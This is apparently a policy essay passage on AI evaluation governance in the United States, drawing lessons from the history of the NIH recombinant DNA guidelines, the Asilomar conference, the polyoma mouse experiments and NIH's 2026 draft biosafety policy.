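The White House says it chose a voluntary scheme to avoid stifling innovation with burdensome rules. There are stronger arguments for it. The voluntary framework took two months to write, while a statute could take years. Speed matters because AISI's tests became too easy within months. Developers know their models better than any official, and they are likely to share more with a partner than with a regulator who might use the information against them. The leading American companies accepted the framework, so making it mandatory would add little unless one of them left.

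Industry worries that the scheme will not stay voluntary. A commentator quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, expected this fear to persist after the order. The events of June made the fear reasonable, because after the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, no developer could be sure what would happen if it declined a White House request. Companies now have some of the burdens of a licensing system but have no published criteria, public record of decisions or clear way to appeal.

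Anthropic, which lost the most from the suspension, concludes that the law should change. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a statute would restrain officials as well as developers. It could specify who decides, on what evidence, by what deadline and with what right of appeal, while leaving the test to an agency that can update it. The argument from speed is a reason to keep the test flexible, but not a reason to leave the rest of the process out of the statute.

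### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed very different responses. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a Department of Energy programme to test advanced models. Developers who refused to take part could not release their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill came half a year before Mythos Preview, so it would have been pre-emptive if Congress had passed it promptly.

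The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation before deployment, but it targets discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so its tests would not cover hacking skills. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set rules on transparency, assessment and the security testing of frontier models.

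A bipartisan discussion draft, released around the time of the executive order, would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act while federal review stayed voluntary, American developers would have fewer binding duties to look for dangerous capabilities than they had when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

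## Loosening or ending a rule when the danger does not appear: recombinant DNA

Biologists feared that recombinant DNA research would cause a disaster, so they halted some of their own experiments and accepted strict safety rules. The disaster never came, whereas AI models learned to break into networks sooner than forecasters had expected. NIH wrote the safety rules in 1976 and had lifted most of them by 1982. The case shows how a rule based on a hypothesis can be relaxed, and how harmful a delay in relaxing it can be.

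### What biologists feared

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, join pieces from two species and put the result into a bacterium. They often attached the foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own, so the gene multiplied as the bacterium did.

The bacterium used in these experiments was usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about a plan to give *E. coli* genes from a monkey virus called SV40. The virus seemed harmless in monkeys, but it caused tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells in test tubes cancerous (Time, *Shaping Life In the Lab*). Robert Pollack, who taught the course, told Berg to stop the experiment in case the bacteria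 spread a cancer gene among people (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz gave up the project.

Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* that called the dangers "immense". They never sent it because they feared retaliation from James Watson, the laboratory's director, according to Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

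Nobody could rule out the danger, because the relevant questions had not been studied. The 1975 *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* states that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect an animal. The scientists doing the work were also poorly prepared to find out. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

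### The halt, Asilomar and the Guidelines

In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put a plasmid with a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the plasmid copied itself and the gene worked. Other laboratories soon asked for plasmids, some to do the tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg told Time in *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked."

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. The 11 signatories included Watson,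 as well as Cohen and Boyer, whose own field the letter restricted.

The letter also said the halt should last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and to oversee experiments that would measure the danger.

Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most agreed that research should resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk. A few experiments would still have to wait, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that protection be "greater at the beginning" and change as scientists learned more.

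The Guidelines that NIH issued in June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They assigned each kind of experiment a level on each of two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the bacterium. The second scale is named after K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice in microbiology |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
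| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | Standard K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have confirmed by feeding it to animals |

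Because the rules graded containment on two scales, NIH could loosen them one step at a time. It could move an experiment from P3 to P2, or accept a weaker bacterium in place of a more expensive laboratory, without deciding whether the whole field was safe.

### The polyoma experiments

Four NIH scientists, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, ran the most direct test of the original fear and published their first results in *Science* in March 1979. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn hamsters and infects mice so easily that mice were a good test of whether bacteria carrying tumour virus DNA could infect an animal.

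They joined polyoma DNA to a plasmid, grew it in weakened K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. They then checked the mice's blood for antibodies to polyoma, which would reveal an infection. They also tested the joined DNA without the bacteria, and versions carried by a virus that infects bacteria. They did the work in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

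The live bacteria with the polyoma plasmid infected no mice, whether the mice swallowed them or were injected with them. The joined DNA also infected none when it held a single copy of the viral genes. But when the researchers cut the polyoma DNA free of the plasmid and injected it, it did infect mice. This control showed that the viral DNA still worked and that the mice could catch it. Tests of AI models often lack such a control.

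The large doses also made the negative result stronger. If 20 mice each swallowed a billion bacteria and none became infected, the rule of three would put the chance that any one bacterium starts an infection below about one in seven billion, assuming each acts independently. A laboratory worker who accidentally swallowed a few thousand would be very unlikely to become infected.

Less reassuringly, some of the material could infect mice when injected, though far less efficiently than the virus itself. It contained two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, from which an animal's cells can recover a complete viral genome. Critics pointed out that joining DNA had therefore created a new route of infection.

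The experiments also covered only one virus, in one species, with a weakened strain of bacteria. They did not test toxin genes, antibiotic resistance or what might happen in soil and rivers. An earlier plant virus study, *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, 1977), had similarly found that a plasmid carrying the virus's DNA did not infect test plants. Together the results made the particular danger Pollack feared look very unlikely and were a good reason to relax the rules for K-12, but not for every organism.

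A lawsuit nearly stopped the study. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director in May 1977, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that opponents went to court that month to block it. A judge ruled for the government in March 1978. The plaintiffs' worry was understandable, since the researchers were making the very thing that had alarmed people, but if the plaintiffs had won, people would have kept arguing about the danger without data.

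### How NIH relaxed the rules

The first loosening took effect on 2 January 1979, two months before the polyoma results appeared in print. It relied mostly on existing knowledge. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, had gathered old and new information about the bacteria used in cloning, and infection experts thought it improbable that the K-12 strain could be turned into an epidemic germ. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted infection experts earlier. A similar gap in expertise led to the opposite mistake in 2019, when the group that proposed a mirror cell missed a danger because no immunologist was present.

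By Fredrickson's account, the Guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but the revision took two more years. NIH had said it would revise them often but had set no procedure for doing so. It also had to finish an environmental impact statement under a law that officials usually applied to projects such as dams. There were two rounds of public hearings, and 170 letters arrived. The looser version had more trouble getting through NIH's parent department than the strict original had. Fredrickson wrote that the rules were "practically frozen" for 30 months while the science kept growing.

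The revised Guidelines added a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed it in public. The NIH director then made the decision. NIH had revised the Guidelines once in the first 30 months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists four more revisions in the next 40 months.

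| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments judged harmless, lowered containment for others and created the procedure for revision |
| January 1980 | Lowered containment for many experiments in K-12, the host in about 80% of studies; many researchers now had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment for more kinds of host cell and changed the notification rules |
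| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Revised the Guidelines again but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going further and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group disagreed. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version by the group's chair, Susan Gottesman, that kept the Guidelines binding and still required prior review of certain experiments.

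That was probably the right choice. Once most cloning was exempt, the remaining rules were much less of a burden, and they applied to organisms whose risks could not be judged from K-12. But the structure lasted a long time. NIH did not end the committee's review of individual gene therapy trials until 2019, 37 years after that vote (NIH, 2019).

### A false alarm or a cheap precaution

Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. He later thought that the danger was imaginary and that the scientists who warned about it had delayed work in their own field by years.

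The dates support part of this complaint. The halt covered two types of experiment for seven months, but the strict rules that followed hardly changed for two and a half years. Researchers were particularly annoyed at having to get NIH's approval for every change to a project. Nobody seems to have calculated how much the halt and the rules delayed discoveries. They did not stop the industry from starting. Boyer's work led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the same year as the Guidelines. Yi also notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene, so the delays were not the same for everyone.

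Berg disagreed with Watson, and thought the technology's success might owe a lot to the early caution. The best argument for this view is that without the Guidelines, legislators might have imposed stricter controls. By 1976, Fredrickson wrote, the Asilomar agreements were losing their hold on scientists, and campaigners in several communities threatened to seek local controls or bans if national standards didn't come soon. Members of the next Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Some proposals included licences, and at least one would have stopped all the research pending a risk assessment. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A statute would have been much harder to relax than guidelines, and rules that outlast their purpose can cost several times what their supporters expected.

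The Guidelines may not be the only reason the bills failed, because scientists also lobbied hard against them. Much of the public alarm had begun with the scientists' own warning. Fredrickson called the original decision honourable but admitted that it led to "dangerous overreaction and exploitation". On this account, the procedure partly repaired a loss of trust that the halt had caused. But if scientists had instead said nothing about an experiment that its critics considered a cancer risk, and this had come out later, the public would probably have trusted them even less.

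Watson's argument also depends on hindsight. In 1974 the people best able to judge the danger had no data, and having time to think was well worth a seven-month delay to two types of experiment. The 30-month freeze is much harder to defend. NIH could have avoided much of it by consulting infection experts in 1975 and including a revision procedure in the first version of its guidelines.

Yi describes a long-standing complaint that the Asilomar meeting treated recombinant DNA as a technical safety problem and left out wider ethical questions and most of the people who might be affected. NIH partly corrected this in December 1978, when it added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. The broader committee then relaxed the rules faster than the old one had, so including outsiders did not prevent loosening.

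### Cambridge and Biogen

Supporters of early rules often cite Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. In 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held combative hearings and told the universities' scientists to speak in plain English. The city halted the higher-risk experiments for several months while a board of residents studied them. The board concluded that such decisions should not be left to the "inner circles of the scientific establishment", but it recommended letting the work continue with safeguards beyond NIH's. The city passed an ordinance along those lines in February 1977.

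Gillum and colleagues argue that the ordinance attracted business. They write that Biogen, an early biotechnology company, chose Cambridge for its pilot plant "precisely because" the rules were consistent, transparent and enforceable, and that the city then became the world's leading centre for the industry. They cite no source for Biogen's reasons. A simpler explanation is that the company wanted to be near its scientists and future recruits, since two of its founders, Walter Gilbert and Phillip Sharp, were professors at Harvard and MIT.

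Genentech did well near San Francisco, which suggests that companies did not need an ordinance like Cambridge's to succeed. A fair test would compare Cambridge with similar university cities that had no such rules, but nobody seems to have done this. The Cambridge case is good evidence that a strict local rule need not drive an industry away. Clear rules may well have reassured investors who remembered the halt of 1976, but the case is only weak evidence that the ordinance attracted the industry.

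Although local rules can succeed in one city, Fredrickson considered a patchwork of state and city rules one of the most serious threats of the period, because a laboratory could face new requirements whenever it moved or worked with a partner elsewhere.

### What made loosening possible

The 1974 letter named two conditions for ending the halt, and scientists could work toward them by measuring the hazard or by building bacteria that would not survive outside a laboratory. If a moratorium lasts until there is a "societal consensus", nobody has a similar task to work on.

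The advisory committee mattered because it could read new evidence and had the authority to recommend changes to the rules. The first 30 months showed that it also needed a procedure for changing them. According to Fredrickson, British scientists started with minimum rules that would develop case by case, while the Americans wrote a long code. A long code makes it clearer to researchers what they may do, but it goes out of date faster and so needs a quick way to be revised.

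Risk experiments need dedicated funding and staff. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that molecular biologists did not normally do such studies and would have to work with specialists in infection and ecology. A scientist who wants to clone genes has little reason to spend two years feeding bacteria to mice. If the funder that writes a rule doesn't also fund the tests that could justify ending it, the rule may last simply because nobody is responsible for testing it.

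The polyoma researchers could also test the feared danger at little risk, an advantage that no procedure can supply. They could create the feared combination in a secure building, using a virus that was not known to make people ill. If the fear had proved right, some mice would have been infected. With mirror organisms and wild gene drives, the decisive experiment could cause the very harm it was meant to test for.

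When the decisive test of a danger is itself unsafe, a rule can still loosen, but only on indirect evidence. The polyoma study was also indirect, since it used mice in place of people, and it was convincing because scientists understood how the virus infects cells and because other findings agreed with it. A regulator could state in advance which combination of safer results would justify each step. Evidence about a component might justify allowing work on that component while the ban on the whole organism stays. Gene drive researchers could move from sealed cages to an isolated island if the cage results and the ecological models agreed. Some of these rules will probably stay stricter than the true danger warrants, because nobody should run the experiment that would prove them unnecessary. That is tolerable if the prohibited work has little value, as with a mirror organism, but a serious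 loss if the work might lead to a vaccine.

### NIH's draft of August 2026

The Guidelines still govern American research with recombinant and synthetic DNA. On 19 August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards in biomedical laboratories. A comparison by NIH (2026) sets out the main changes. It refers to risk groups, which rank biological agents from 1 (not known to cause disease in healthy adults) to 4 (the most dangerous).

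| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Natural human pathogens, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins and prions, where there is a known or potential risk to human health |
| Low-risk projects | Local committees may not delegate a review | One or a few members may approve certain classes of work for the committee |
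| Lowering containment | NIH must approve every case | The local committee decides for group 2; NIH decides the first request for groups 3 and 4 |
| Incident reports | Available under freedom of information law | Posted on the institution's website |
| Genetically modified plants | Covered | Not covered |

The Guidelines grew out of fears in the 1970s about a technique, so a laboratory that modifies a harmless bacterium can need a committee's approval, while one that grows an unmodified pathogen may not. The draft's wider scope would correct this by making the hazard to people the main reason for requiring approval. The draft would also apply to privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money.

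The lighter treatment of low-risk work continues the loosening that began in 1979. The rule on containment is especially sensible. Once NIH has agreed that a dangerous agent can be handled at a lower containment level, a local committee can approve the same step for other projects. NIH would then spend its time on new questions instead of repeating a good decision for each laboratory. Delegated review is riskier, because a single reviewer can misjudge a project, but a reviewer with doubts can send it to the full committee. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, had surveyed people in the field on how to streamline such reviews and sent NIH its response in March.

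The draft also proposes a national centre to analyse accidents and near misses, according to CITI Program (2026), which trains researchers in compliance. The centre's analyses would provide the kind of evidence that later revisions depend on. Laboratories could report near misses in confidence, and NIH would not use those reports to punish them if nothing had escaped and nobody had been infected.

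Tucholski (2026) argues that rules triggered by particular organisms or genetic sequences fit synthetic cells badly, because these cells range from simple mixtures of molecules to entities with a genome. A cell built entirely from laboratory-made parts might be neither a natural pathogen nor a genetically modified organism, so it is unclear whether NIH's draft policy would cover it. NIH asked for comments on this sort of unintended gap until 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.
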